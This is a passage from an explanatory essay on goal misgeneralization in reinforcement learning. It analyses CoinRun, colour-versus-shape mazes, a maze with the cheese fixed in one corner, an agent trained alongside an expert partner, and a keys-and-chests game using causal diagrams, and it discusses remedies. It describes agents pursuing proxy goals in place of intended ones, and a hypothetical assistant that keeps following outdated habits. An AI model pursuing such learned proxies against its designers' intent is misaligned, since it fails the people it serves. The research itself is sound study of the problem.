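Shah and colleagues' replication differed from the original experiment in using V-MPO instead of PPO, giving the agent a form of memory, and averaging the results over ten training runs. For each run, they tested the best version of the agent on 1,000 episodes. When the coin was always at the end of the level in training, this agent also learned to reach the end and usually ignored coins in the middle.

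It did so even though Shah and colleagues drew its training levels from almost 100 million seeds, about 1,000 times as many as in the original experiment. This fits the prediction that more seeds will not help. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so they are not a controlled test of the number of levels, but they make it unlikely that 100,000 levels were too few. Researchers disagree about whether any training method can learn the target from such levels alone.

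The remedy in this replication was to move the coin slightly. Shah and colleagues sampled its position in steps of 10% of the level's length. For the rightmost 20%, this would give three equally likely positions, at 80%, 90% and 100%, so two thirds of the training levels would have the coin before the end. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin anywhere in the level, but in as few as 2% of levels. Both changes worked, so the coin need not appear everywhere in training, and most training levels can stay unchanged.

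As with random placement, some of these coins may lie on the route to the end. The share of levels with moved coins is therefore an upper limit on the share of levels that train the agent to prefer the coin.

The diagram does not explain why the agent also collected coins far to the left of any in training. One possible reason is that the image is centred on the character, so a coin on a platform near the start can look much like one near the end if the end wall is out of view. The image the agent acts on can therefore resemble many training images even when the level as a whole is new. With the default coin position, the coin is always near the wall, so the agent never practises collecting coins away from it.

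### The yellow line

In Langosco and colleagues' second maze game, every object is placed at random, so the agent can't learn to head for a particular location. The agent is trained to reach a yellow line, then has to choose between a yellow gem and a red line.

The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it usually went to the gem. In mazes where it could reach the gem without passing through the red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

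The colour and the shape have a common cause, which is the picture that the program draws at the goal's position:

colour ← drawn object → shape

Unlike the level length in CoinRun, this common cause has the same value in every training level. Colour and shape therefore don't vary, so strictly speaking they have no correlation. The training rewards are equally compatible with seeking yellow objects, seeking lines, seeking only yellow lines, or seeking anything that looks different from the rest of the maze.

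The diagram also does not show which of the two features is the target. In CoinRun, the agent is rewarded for reaching the coin, which is still present in the test levels. In this maze, the agent is rewarded for reaching a yellow line, but the test contains no yellow line. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines. If the designer wanted yellow objects, the agent chose correctly 89% of the time.

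A test maze becomes a distinguishing level only once someone has decided which object should give reward. That decision also determines how to break the link between colour and shape in training. If the designer wants the agent to seek lines, training could include lines of many colours, along with yellow gems that give no reward. If the designer wants it to seek yellow objects, training could include yellow objects of many shapes, along with red lines that give no reward.

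### Colour channels and random seeds

Langosco and colleagues' result suggests that the agent prefers colour to shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them on over 10 million episodes to investigate this preference. They found that much of the preference came from how computers store colours.

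They first reproduced the original result with the same code and noticed that the comparison between the two objects was uneven. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it, which made the line invisible about half the time and the gem invisible about 20% of the time. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore drew new objects in pure colours and kept both shapes visible. They used mazes of 5 by 5 cells without dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. These mazes also shortened a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. The first agent they trained in this version still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so poor visibility could not fully explain the original result.

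They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed and tested them on the same 1,000 new mazes. They measured capability by average episode length, which was 4 steps for a typical trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. They also estimated accidental contact again. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

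Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several equally capable agents had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. When it was blue, some agents lost much of their ability to reach either object. A general preference for colour over shape does not explain the different results for red and green lines, since neither is yellow.

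The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Pure yellow consists of red and green without blue. On a black background, the objects therefore appear as follows:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |
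| Blue line | Nothing | Nothing | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |

An agent can find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. To an agent that relies on green, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, while a red line is invisible. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, this agent goes to the gem because it can detect nothing else. An observer would conclude that it prefers colour to shape. The same agent might choose a green line over the gem and appear to prefer shape.

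Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation by training another 100 agents with black backgrounds in place of the original textures. The results for red and green lines became much more alike, which suggests that the textures had favoured one channel. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred green lines to red lines also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line (R² = 0.56), as the explanation predicts.

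This leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred a green line to a red line but preferred the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well. The researchers note that their simplified mazes may have been too uniform for agents to learn more general features. An agent trained on more varied images might have a real preference for colour or shape.

The diagram of the yellow line needs different variables to account for these results:

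red-channel pattern ← drawn object → green-channel pattern

Each pattern contains the line's shape and part of its colour, so the agent's options in training were not "colour" and "shape". But this diagram does not show which channel an agent will use either. That depended on the random seed, which set both the network's initial weights and its training mazes, so the experiment does not show which of the two made the difference.

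Rare outcomes also depended on the seed. In a larger experiment, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines visible in a single channel. If an outcome occurs in one training run out of 500, training ten agents gives only about a 2% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.998^10 ≈ 0.02). Consistent behaviour across a few runs therefore shows what is typical but does not guarantee that the next run will match.

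### Deconfounded state abstraction

Instead of changing the levels, one could adjust for the common cause. *DSAP* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method of this kind, called deconfounded state abstraction, for agents that receive an explicit description of their goal. The method is meant to remove the effect of an unobserved common cause and to give the agent a description of its situation without irrelevant details.

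In their main example, a robot learns to lift a cube and then has to lift a sphere. They treat the object's shape as a common cause z of the overall state s and the goal g, both of which influence the robot's action a. If z were observable, the standard adjustment would be

P(a | do(s)) = Σ P(a | s, z) · P(z),

where the sum runs over the possible shapes. Its usefulness depends on whether more than one shape occurs in training. Wang and colleagues describe the lifting task as using a cube in training and a sphere in the test, and they mention no variation in shape during training. With cubes alone, P(cube) = 1 and the sum has a single term:

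P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s, cube).

The unadjusted training data give the same probability, and it contains no information about spheres. The ten-column game had the same problem.

Wang and colleagues assume that the agent cannot observe z or sample the test goals in advance, so they do not use this formula directly. They replace z with a learned causal graph of the environment. The graph records which parts of the current state, together with the action, influence each part of the next state. The method averages over several sampled graphs. It uses them to filter out irrelevant parts of the state, such as a block that the robot can't move, and gives them to the part of the network that chooses actions. The graph is learned from how objects respond to the robot's actions, which varies in training even if their shape does not.

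The method had the highest average success rate in all three robot tasks with changed test conditions. These are averages over ten training runs:

| Task and change in the test | Wang and colleagues' method | Best competing method | Their method without state abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting: sphere instead of cube | 94.6% | 90.1% | 69.6% |
| Wiping: more friction | 96.9% | 81.6% | 71.8% |
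| Stacking: new shapes and colours, plus an immovable block | 89.9% | 86.9% | 58.3% |

The reported spreads between runs were about 7 to 11 percentage points for the methods in the first two columns. The advantage over the best competitor is therefore clear for wiping, but for lifting and stacking it is small compared with this variation. The filtering made a larger difference. A deliberately wrong causal graph also reduced success, to 77.4% for lifting, so the method benefited from learning how the environment works.

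These gains do not show that adjustment can identify a target without variation in training. The robot receives its goal as an input, and the experiments measure how often it achieves that goal after the environment changes. A robot that fails to lift a sphere may lack the skill. In CoinRun and the yellow-line maze, the agent can reach either object or place, but it cannot learn from the training rewards which one to pursue.

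CoinRun also violates an assumption in the theory behind the method. Wang and colleagues prove that the causal graph is identifiable if, among other conditions, it satisfies faithfulness, meaning that every statistical independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph rather than an exact coincidence between variables. In the default CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the end of the level. Given where the level ends, the coin's position adds no information about the reward, even though the coin causes it. An algorithm could therefore leave out the arrow from the coin and keep the end of the level as the apparent cause.

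## Levels restricted by the designer: cheese in one corner and the expert partner

CoinRun's original rules already put the coin at the end of the level, but in the first maze game, the researchers created the correlation themselves. The original game builds each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, a standard method for joining points in a network without loops, then places the cheese at random. Langosco and colleagues instead trained their agent, drawn as a mouse, with the cheese always in the upper right corner, an idea they took from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. When they tested the agent with the cheese at random spots, it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

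The designer restricts training to a narrow subset of the mazes that the original game can produce. The designer could do this by generating mazes under the original rules and discarding those in which the cheese isn't in the corner, which is selection in the strict sense, or by rewriting the line of code that places the cheese, which is an intervention. Both methods put the cheese in the corner of every training maze, but they can produce different mazes around it.

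### Filtering and fixing

The difference arises because the mazes vary in size, from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and only a large maze has squares far from its corner. In a forum discussion of the maze agents, monte m used this fact to explain why some cheese positions were much rarer than others in a sample of 10,000 random mazes. If the cheese offset is the distance between the cheese and the corner, the original game contains the arrow

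maze size → cheese offset.

Filtering and fixing change this diagram in different ways:

filtering: maze size → cheese offset → level kept

fixing: maze size (no arrow) cheese offset = 0

Keeping only the generated mazes with an offset of zero leaves the arrow from maze size to offset in place. Small mazes are more likely to have an offset of zero, so a larger share of them pass the filter, which changes the mix of sizes. Fixing the offset at zero when the mazes are generated removes the arrow and leaves the mix of sizes unchanged.

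A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that half of all mazes have 3 by 3 squares and half have 25 by 25, and that the cheese is equally likely to be on any square. It is then in the corner of a small maze with probability 1/9 and in the corner of a large one with probability 1/625. Among the mazes that pass the filter,

P(small | cheese in corner) = (1/9) / (1/9 + 1/625) = 625/634 ≈ 98.6%.

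If the programmer instead fixes the cheese in the corner, the share of small mazes stays at 50%. A training set of 100,000 mazes would then contain 50,000 large ones, compared with about 1,400 after filtering.

The walls in real mazes hardly change the result. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a study of one of the trained networks, reports that the side of every maze is an odd number of squares, that every second square in each direction is always open, and that the passages between these squares form no loops. A 3-by-3 maze therefore has four such squares joined by three passages, or 7 open squares. A 25-by-25 maze has 169 joined by 168, or 337. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any open square, filtering makes 337/344, or 98.0%, of the mazes small. If we again ignore walls and assume that all twelve odd sizes from 3 to 25 are equally common, filtering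 raises the share of 3-by-3 mazes from 8.3% to about 52% and lowers the share of 25-by-25 mazes from 8.3% to 0.7%.

A designer who filtered the mazes might notice the effect on the cheese but not that large mazes had become rare. An agent that has rarely seen a large maze may get lost in one, and its low reward in the test would then be partly due to a lack of skill. The designer could correct the mix of sizes by counting each large maze 625/9, or about 69, times as much as a small one. No weighting would bring back mazes with the cheese elsewhere, as with the strict filter in the ten-column game.

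### How the researchers placed the cheese

Langosco and colleagues write only that they modified the game so that the cheese was always in the corner, which could mean either that they changed the placement rule or that they searched for suitable mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes the same training runs more specifically. For each of 15 networks, numbered n = 1 to 15, the training game put the cheese on a random free square among the n-by-n squares at the upper right. This describes a new placement rule. The file names in *procgen-tools*, the shard theory team's collection of programs for studying these networks, also suggest one. The network with n = 5, for example, is called "rand_region_5".

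Fixing the cheese in the upper right corner would also have been easier than filtering for mazes that have it there. That corner is always open and the mouse can reach every open square, so a programmer can put the cheese there without checking the rest of the maze. In the two-size example, a filter would keep only 5.6% of mazes, so the programmer would have to generate about 1.8 million to get 100,000.

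The researchers therefore probably fixed the cheese's position, though these descriptions do not quite prove it. Langosco and colleagues have published their code, and counting the maze sizes in the modified game could provide a further check, since a filter would leave a disproportionate share of small mazes. The agent's skill is less informative, because even the 1,400 large mazes that survive the filter in the example exceed the 500 to 1,000 levels that agents needed in other Procgen games before they began to generalize.

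If the researchers did fix the position, the resulting diagram closely resembles that of CoinRun:

corner position ← maze size → cheese position

The size of the maze determines where its upper right corner is, and the new rule puts the cheese there. This diagram follows from the placement rule and does not appear in any of these studies. The designer created the correlation by restricting where the cheese goes, not by filtering out mazes, so the remedy is to change the placement rule again rather than restore discarded mazes.

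### Widening the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the cheese placed randomly in a square region at the upper right of the maze, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. They then tested the agents in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the cheese.

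Going to the corner was an imperfect proxy for reaching the cheese. Because of regularities in the generator, a 5-by-5 region contains at least nine open squares. If the cheese is equally likely to be on each of them, it is in the corner itself in at most one maze in nine. A mouse that ran to the corner and stayed there would miss the cheese in many training mazes, although it would sometimes come across it on the way.

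A 2-by-2 region is much less informative. It contains the corner, a square that is always a wall, and two squares that may each connect the corner to the rest of the maze. If only one of these two is open, the mouse has to cross it to reach the corner, so it collects the cheese wherever the cheese is in the region. If both are open, the mouse can miss the cheese only when the cheese is in the square the mouse did not cross, which happens in one such maze out of three. This may be why Mini and colleagues found that the networks with n = 1 and n = 2 did not pursue cheese outside the upper right 5-by-5 region.

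With a larger region, the corner becomes an imperfect proxy, and the reward discourages staying there. Going to the region first and looking for the cheese there remains an almost perfect proxy, because a mouse that does so finds the cheese in every training maze. It only loses time on an occasional detour, when the passage towards the corner is not the one that leads to the cheese. With the same discount as in CoinRun, a detour of 20 steps reduces the value of the cheese from 10 to about 9.8.

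The diagnosis of a designer restriction therefore predicts that an agent trained with the cheese fixed in the corner may ignore it elsewhere, and that widening the region where cheese is placed will teach the agent to look for it within that region. The results fit both predictions. Because no training maze contains cheese outside the region, the diagnosis does not predict how the agent will treat cheese there, or how wide the region must be before the agent stops relying on location.

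In CoinRun, placing coins in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to learn to collect coins anywhere. In a maze 25 squares wide, a region of 5 squares also covers 20% of the width, yet the mouse still often preferred the corner. One possible reason is that the agent's view is centred on the character in CoinRun but shows the whole grid in the maze, so cheese at the lower left appears in a part of the picture where the network has rarely or never seen any. This explanation remains untested, because the experiments also used different training algorithms.

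Small mazes make the sweep harder to interpret. A 5-by-5 region covers an entire 3-by-3 or 5-by-5 maze, so the agent had probably practised with cheese at any location in mazes of those sizes. A region of size 15 completely covers seven of the twelve possible maze sizes. The improvement with wider regions may therefore come from having unrestricted cheese in more mazes, from having cheese farther from the corner in the large mazes, or from both.

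Filtering would also have changed the mix of maze sizes. In the two-size example, 98.6% of the mazes that pass the filter are small when the region has size 1, but only 70.9% when it has size 16, so agents trained with wider regions would also have had more practice in large mazes. With a fixed placement rule, the share of small mazes stays at 50% for every region size, and the sweep changes only the placement of the cheese. Later experiments instead mixed in a small share of mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

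### Whether the cheese still mattered

Mini and colleagues examined the network trained with the 5-by-5 region in detail. To find out whether the cheese influenced the mouse, they needed mazes in which the cheese and the corner lay in different directions. Because the mazes have no loops, the mouse has only one direct path to the cheese and one to the corner. In many mazes these paths start together and separate at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. In others, the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse does not have to choose between them.

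The test sample was 10,000 mazes, excluding those without a decision square and those with the cheese already in the 5-by-5 corner region. In the remaining 5,239, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It pursued either the cheese or the corner, depending on the maze, and in some mazes it went to neither, so it had clearly not replaced the cheese with the corner as its goal.

The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner, when the path from the decision square to the cheese was long, and when the straight-line distance between them was large. A statistical model with these three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. The effect of straight-line distance is unexpected because the mouse has to walk around walls, so only the length of the path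 should matter for an agent trying to reach the cheese quickly. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby makes the mouse pursue it, though they are less sure about the effect of straight-line distance than about that of path length.

These are correlations, and maze size could confound them:

distance from cheese to corner ← maze size → chance of reaching the cheese

A large distance is possible only in a large maze, which may be harder for other reasons. Maze size was not among the eleven features that Mini and colleagues tested, so part of the apparent effect of distance could be due to size. Moving the cheese within a single maze avoids this problem because the size and walls stay the same. The shard theory team's software has a function that does this.

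Mini and colleagues also intervened on the network itself. About halfway through, the network represents the maze in 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. In 11 channels, high values appeared at the location of the cheese. To test whether the mouse used this information, the researchers ran the network on a second maze, copied the values of those 11 channels into the network's run on the first maze, and let that run finish.

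Across 200 mazes, copying the channels from another maze with cheese in the same place changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the figure was 40%. The recorded position of the cheese therefore influenced the mouse's choice. If the channels affected the mouse only by recording that position, copying them from a maze with cheese in the same place should have changed nothing, so the 11% suggests that they also carry some other information.

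The effect was much smaller when Mini and colleagues averaged over every square in 30 mazes. Values from a maze with the cheese at a random location changed the probabilities of the mouse's actions by 1.26% on average, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was at the same location. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. An average over all squares could hide larger effects at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

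Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels was often enough to steer the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Moving the real cheese was more effective than changing the channels, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

In a further experiment, the researchers calculated how the network's activity differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference from the network's activity made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese. Adding a similarly calculated difference for the corner made the mouse more likely to go there. Applying both changes at once produced both effects, which suggests that the two tendencies are at least partly separate. But adding the cheese difference did not make the mouse seek cheese more often, and subtracting the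 corner difference did not make it avoid the corner.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* traces the conflict to later channels in the same network, which seem to represent directions. High values in one of them mean "go right". At decision squares where this channel was highly active, the mouse went right in 98% of cases, both when the cheese was in the 5-by-5 region and when it was elsewhere. When the cheese was in the region, it was always in that direction. When it was elsewhere, the path to the cheese led right in only 33% of cases, and in the other 65% the mouse was following the path to the corner.

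Another channel represents "go up". The author set it to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the lower right corner, where going up is seldom useful. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. It succeeded in 15.7% of the mazes where it had previously failed, and failed in 3.5% where it had previously succeeded, both as shares of all 1,000 mazes. The channel had therefore been steering the mouse away from cheese it could reach.

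These findings fit the refined proxy. With a 5-by-5 region, the mouse needed to head for the upper right and then find the cheese there, and the network learned to do both. In training, both tendencies almost always led the mouse in the same direction. The author's "wild guess" is that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and later learned to seek cheese, without fully losing the earlier habit. No one has tested this by experimenting on the network during training.

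### A partner that was always right

In the maze, the researchers set out to produce goal misgeneralization, whereas Shah and colleagues describe a restriction that other designers had chosen for a different purpose. It concerns MEDAL-ADR, the agent in the three-dimensional world that got stuck when they turned its view upside down. MEDAL-ADR has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes and that it does not know at the start. It receives a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each incorrect one.

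The designers wanted the agent to learn from others, so some training episodes included an expert partner, a simple program that visited the spheres in the correct order. The partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and continue alone. Five spheres have 120 possible orders, so copying the partner is much easier than finding the correct order by trial and error.

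Reconstructed from this description, the causal diagram is

partner type → partner's route ← correct order → which visits earn reward

The target is to visit the spheres in the correct order, and the proxy is to visit them in the partner's order. The correct order is a common cause of the partner's route and the rewards, but the route matches the correct order only if the partner is an expert. Whenever the agent had a partner in training, that partner was an expert, so the agent was never penalized for following it.

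Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with an "anti-expert", which always went to a wrong sphere next. They would have liked the agent to follow it at first, notice the penalty and then explore on its own, but it kept following the anti-expert and collecting penalties. They ran 100 episodes with different random seeds for each type of partner, in worlds of 32 by 32 metres with five spheres and randomly generated obstacles. With the anti-expert, the agent's total reward was well below zero, far worse than the 0 or 1 it would usually have earned by acting randomly or doing nothing.

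The agent could still find its way around obstacles, so this was not a failure of navigation. It also received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. The test introduced new types of partner and also kept the partner in the world for the whole episode. Keeping the partner there could have encouraged the agent to keep following, but it does not explain the difference in results between partners, because Shah and colleagues also tested the agent with an expert.

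The training procedure may also have strengthened the proxy by giving the network an extra task, predicting where the partner was relative to the agent. This task did not reward the agent for following the partner, but it did require the network to keep track of the partner. The experiment does not show how much of the agent's reliance on the partner came from this task and how much came from the partner always being right.

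The disappearing partner plays a similar role to the wider region in the maze. An agent that only wanted to stay close to its partner would not know what to do once the partner was gone, so these episodes favoured agents that remembered the order. But in these episodes, an agent that remembers the partner's order does just as well as one that cares about the correct order. The designers varied whether the partner was present, but the diagram shows that they also needed to vary whether the partner's order was correct.

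More seeds would only have produced new orders, obstacles and sphere positions for the same kind of partner. Including unreliable partners should help. Suppose that each correct visit earns 1 point, each incorrect one costs 1 point, and a share q of partners are anti-experts. An agent that always follows its partner then earns an average of

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

per visit, or 0.8 if one partner in ten is an anti-expert. An agent that stops following after a penalty can do better, provided that it learns to find the order by itself. The developers of MEDAL-ADR have proposed training with a wider range of partners so that the agent learns whom to imitate. Shah and colleagues repeat this proposal without testing it on this agent, though more varied training did solve the problem in CoinRun and in another of their games, where an agent collects apples while monsters chase it.

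The designers fixed the partner's type by programming an expert. If they had instead used partners of varying skill and filtered out the episodes in which the partner failed, they would also have favoured worlds in which success was easy, perhaps with few obstacles or with the spheres close together. The agent would then have had less practice in difficult worlds.

Before designers can vary a feature, they have to notice that it is constant. Langosco and colleagues knew that they had put the cheese in the corner. The reliability of a partner is easier to overlook, because an expert is the obvious choice for teaching an agent to learn from others. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that learned to schedule meetings before the COVID-19 pandemic. It might keep booking restaurants for someone who now prefers video calls, because its training never distinguished following that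 person's preferences from booking restaurants.

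## Proxies on the path to reward: keys and chests

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the proxy had no effect on the reward. In Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests game, collecting keys is the proxy, and an agent without keys earns nothing. The lever game is the closest match among the invented games, because pulling the lever released the coin.

Collecting keys therefore helped the agent get reward in training. Its mistake was to keep collecting them when it had more than it could use.

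### The rules and their origin

The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. When it touches a key, the key goes into an inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the image. When it touches a chest while holding at least one key, the chest opens, one key disappears from the inventory and the agent receives a reward. The agent receives no reward for picking up a key.

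The original game, Heist, has a single gem behind its locks, according to *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, the package description of the Procgen suite. The adaptation has many chests instead, so an agent can have too few or too many keys.

Langosco and colleagues credit the idea to Matthew Barnett, who proposed it in 2019 as a simple way to show a trained agent pursuing the wrong goal. Barnett suggested training an agent where chests are plentiful and keys are rare, then testing it where the opposite holds. The agent might learn to collect as many keys as possible, because it would nearly always run into a chest on the way to the next key. Barnett compared this with the human craving for calories, which were scarce for our ancestors but are now abundant.

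### Why this is not confounding

Reconstructed from these rules, the causal diagram is

key collected → key in inventory → chest opened → reward

chest reached → chest opened

A chest opens only if the agent has a key and reaches the chest. Opening it removes a key from the inventory, so a complete diagram would need a separate inventory variable for each time step to avoid a loop.

If a programmer adds a key directly to the inventory of an agent that has run out of keys but still has chests within reach, the agent can open one more chest and earn one more reward. Moving CoinRun's end wall earns the agent no extra reward. The link between keys and reward is therefore causal, not just confounding, because an association that came only from a common cause would disappear when someone set the number of keys directly.

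Some confounding can exist alongside this effect. In an open maze, for example, both keys and chests are easy to reach:

keys collected ← maze layout → chests reached

Comparing only mazes with the same layout would remove this association, but the effect of keys on reward would remain.

Other work on similar games also treats such steps as mediators. In *Reinforcement Learning of Causal Variables Using Mediation Analysis* (2020), an algorithm used an agent's experience in a key-and-door task to identify opening the door as a mediating cause of success. Keys can still be spuriously linked to other outcomes, as in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020), where they wrongly seem to improve an agent's health.

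*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) contains some of the few published causal diagrams of proxy goals. In the general diagram, some variable X increases both the proxy and the target. If X is the proxy, pursuing it increases the target directly, which the paper calls side-effect alignment. For example, a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible keeps the floor clean until it finds a way to scatter the dust and sweep again.

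Collecting keys fits this description while chests are plentiful. Langosco and colleagues classify this case under "instrumental goals", in the sense that keys are a means of opening chests. This is easy to confuse with "instrumental alignment", which *Risks from Learned Optimization* uses for the reverse case, where the target is a means to the proxy. For instance, a robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner cleans the floor to get it.

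In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a formal test for such steps. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if, for every optimal policy, a different decision would change the expected reward even if it could affect the reward only through that variable. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through the variable to the reward. The number of keys meets this condition, but the position of CoinRun's end wall does not.

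### What a key is worth

If we ignore time, an agent that collects n keys and can reach c chests earns at most

reward = min(n, c),

the smaller of the two numbers, with one point per chest. The nth key therefore adds 1 if n is no larger than c, and 0 otherwise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game with two types of level, whose numbers make the difference easy to see:

| Level | Value of each of the first three keys | Value of each further key | Value of one more chest | Highest possible reward |
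|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 1 | No further keys | 0 | 3 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

When there are fewer keys than chests, min(n, c) is n, so the reward equals the number of keys collected, as long as the agent opens a chest with each one. In levels with twice as many chests as keys, the agent never holds more keys than there are closed chests. With three keys and six chests, for example, four chests are still closed when the agent is down to its last key. The agent therefore never encounters a useless key, and more levels with the same ratio would not change this.

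The arrows are the same in both types of level, because collecting a key still puts it in the inventory and the agent still needs a key to open a chest. However, the size of a key's effect on reward depends on how many chests are left, and the diagram does not show this. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own method, which can identify an incentive from the arrows but cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

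Surplus keys also cost time. Both published versions of the game use the same discount as CoinRun, 0.999 per step. Suppose that every move from one object to the next takes 10 steps and that a level has ten keys and three chests. An agent that alternates between keys and chests opens the chests at steps 20, 40 and 60, while one that collects all ten keys first opens them at steps 110, 120 and 130. Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculate the return by discounting a chest opened at step s by 0.999^(s−1), so

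alternating: 0.999^19 + 0.999^39 + 0.999^59 ≈ 2.89

all keys first: 0.999^109 + 0.999^119 + 0.999^129 ≈ 2.66.

Collecting the seven useless keys reduces the return by only about 8%. But episodes in the rebuilt game end after 128 steps, so the second agent would never reach the third chest. Its return would fall to 1.78, a loss of 38%. The effect of over-collecting therefore depends heavily on the time limit.

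### What the trained agent did

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with two chests for every key, then tested it with two keys for every chest. The agent could use only half of the keys, but it routinely went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests. The researchers summarize its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

Occasionally, the agent tried to reach the keys shown in the inventory display and spent the rest of the episode on this, leaving chests unopened. These pictures of keys are not on the path to reward:

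picture of key ← key in inventory → chest opened

Touching the picture of a key in the display would achieve nothing, even in a training level. The agent seems to have been drawn to anything that looked like a key, including things it couldn't collect. The display may have been less of a problem in training because an agent with few keys and many chests soon uses up the keys it holds.

The average reward was much lower in the test levels than in the training levels, which supports the diagnosis but does not measure how much reward the agent lost by over-collecting. If training levels have n keys and 2n chests, and test levels have 2n keys and n chests, the best possible reward is n in both. But Langosco and colleagues give only the ratios, and if the test levels had fewer chests than the training levels had keys, even a perfect agent would earn less reward in the test levels.

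Langosco and colleagues' explanation is that collecting keys may be easier to learn because it is "less sparse" than opening chests. This needs interpretation, since the game gives no reward for picking up a key. In a training level with three keys, a successful agent picks up keys and opens chests equally often, three times each. But keys come first, and an unskilled agent may pick up keys without reaching a chest. Once the critic has learned that keys tend to lead to chests, its estimate of future reward should rise as soon as the agent picks one up, and training would then reinforce the actions that led to the key. This account fits how the algorithm works, but they examined the critic only in CoinRun.

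*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives a different reason, which is that valuing a useful proxy directly saves computation. The agent does not have to work out which steps lead to the target in each new situation. This works only while the causal relationship between proxy and target stays stable, as it did in the training mazes, where one more key always let the agent open one more chest.

The timing of rewards does provide evidence about the target. The same paper gives the example of a button that always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, where nothing else can turn it on. An agent that wants to press the button and one that wants the lamp lit behave identically, but the reward's delay shows that it comes from the lamp. In the maze, the reward likewise arrives when a chest opens. Even if a critic learned this correctly, the agent could still have a habit of collecting every key, because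 that habit works well in training.

### Remedies for surplus keys

Moving the keys around should not help, because a key opens a chest wherever the agent finds it. In the rebuilt game, which places the mouse, keys and chests at random in every level, agents trained with scarce keys still collect too many.

Varying the ratio of keys to chests should help, because surplus keys change what collecting a key leads to. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this and found that ordinary training avoided the problem only once about one training level in ten had surplus keys. An agent trained only on levels with surplus keys would never learn what to do when keys are scarce.

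Even a level with ten keys and three chests does not always penalize over-collecting. All the keys might lie on the shortest route through the chests, in which case picking them up costs nothing. In the example with 10 steps between objects, the discount alone makes the average loss small. If one level in ten has surplus keys, an agent that collects them all loses

0.1 × (2.89 − 2.66) ≈ 0.02

per level, or less than 1% of its return. With the 128-step limit, the average loss is about 0.11.

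A designer could increase this loss by penalizing surplus keys. A penalty of 0.1 for each key left in the inventory at the end would reduce the reward of the agent with seven spare keys by another 0.7. This would make a small share of surplus-key levels more effective, but it would change nothing in levels without surplus keys, where an agent that opens a chest with every key has none left over. Penalizing every key by 0.1 instead would not fix this, because a key that opens a chest would still add 0.9 to the reward and the agent would still learn to take them all. The penalty could also make the agent avoid a useful route with a spare key on it.

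Another option is to penalize each step explicitly. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes a small game in which an agent must fetch a key and then open a door at the end of a corridor. Opening the door earns a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01 to encourage the most direct route. In the maze example, the same penalty would subtract 0.7 for 70 wasted steps, roughly three times the loss from discounting. *Breaking Habits* uses the game to study a different problem, so it does not test whether the penalty prevents over-collecting.

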